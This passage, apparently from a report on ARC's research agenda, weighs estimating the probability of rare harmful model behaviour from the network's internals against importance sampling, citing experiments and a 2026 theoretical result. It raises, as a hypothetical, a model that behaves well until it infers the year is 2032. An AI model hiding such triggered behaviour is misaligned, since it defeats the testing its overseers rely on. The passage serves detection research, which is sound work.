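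The case for studying a model's internals is strongest where nobody can find a harmful input. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that computes a cryptographic hash, a scrambled code for its input. Finding an input that produces one particular code is practically impossible, so importance sampling would estimate that code's probability as zero. But treating the code as random gives a good estimate. Hilton imagines a similar case in which a model behaves well until it infers that the year is 2032. Testers may be unable to write a convincing newspaper from that year, but an estimator might detect that several internal checks would together trigger the behaviour.

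Experimental support for this approach is still limited. Matolcsi cites as a negative result for ARC's ideas that importance sampling beat recombination. Parulekar and Liu's later results weaken that point, because recombination clearly beat importance sampling after they fixed the code and dropped the fitted adjustments. But they used the same tiny models, with random strings as inputs and a single token as the event.

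ARC has since turned to theory. Hilton describes a conjecture that whenever random sampling can estimate a quantity, a method that uses the network's structure can estimate it at least as well. Parulekar and Liu report that the method in a 2026 paper by Wilson Wu, Hilton and others beats sampling for some wide networks with random weights, including on rare events. Those networks are untrained, so they have no learned harmful behaviour. A commenter on *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* who had returned to ARC wrote that the group's answers to most of Matolcsi's questions were clearer and easier to falsify in 2026 than in 2025, which could make the approach succeed or fail faster.
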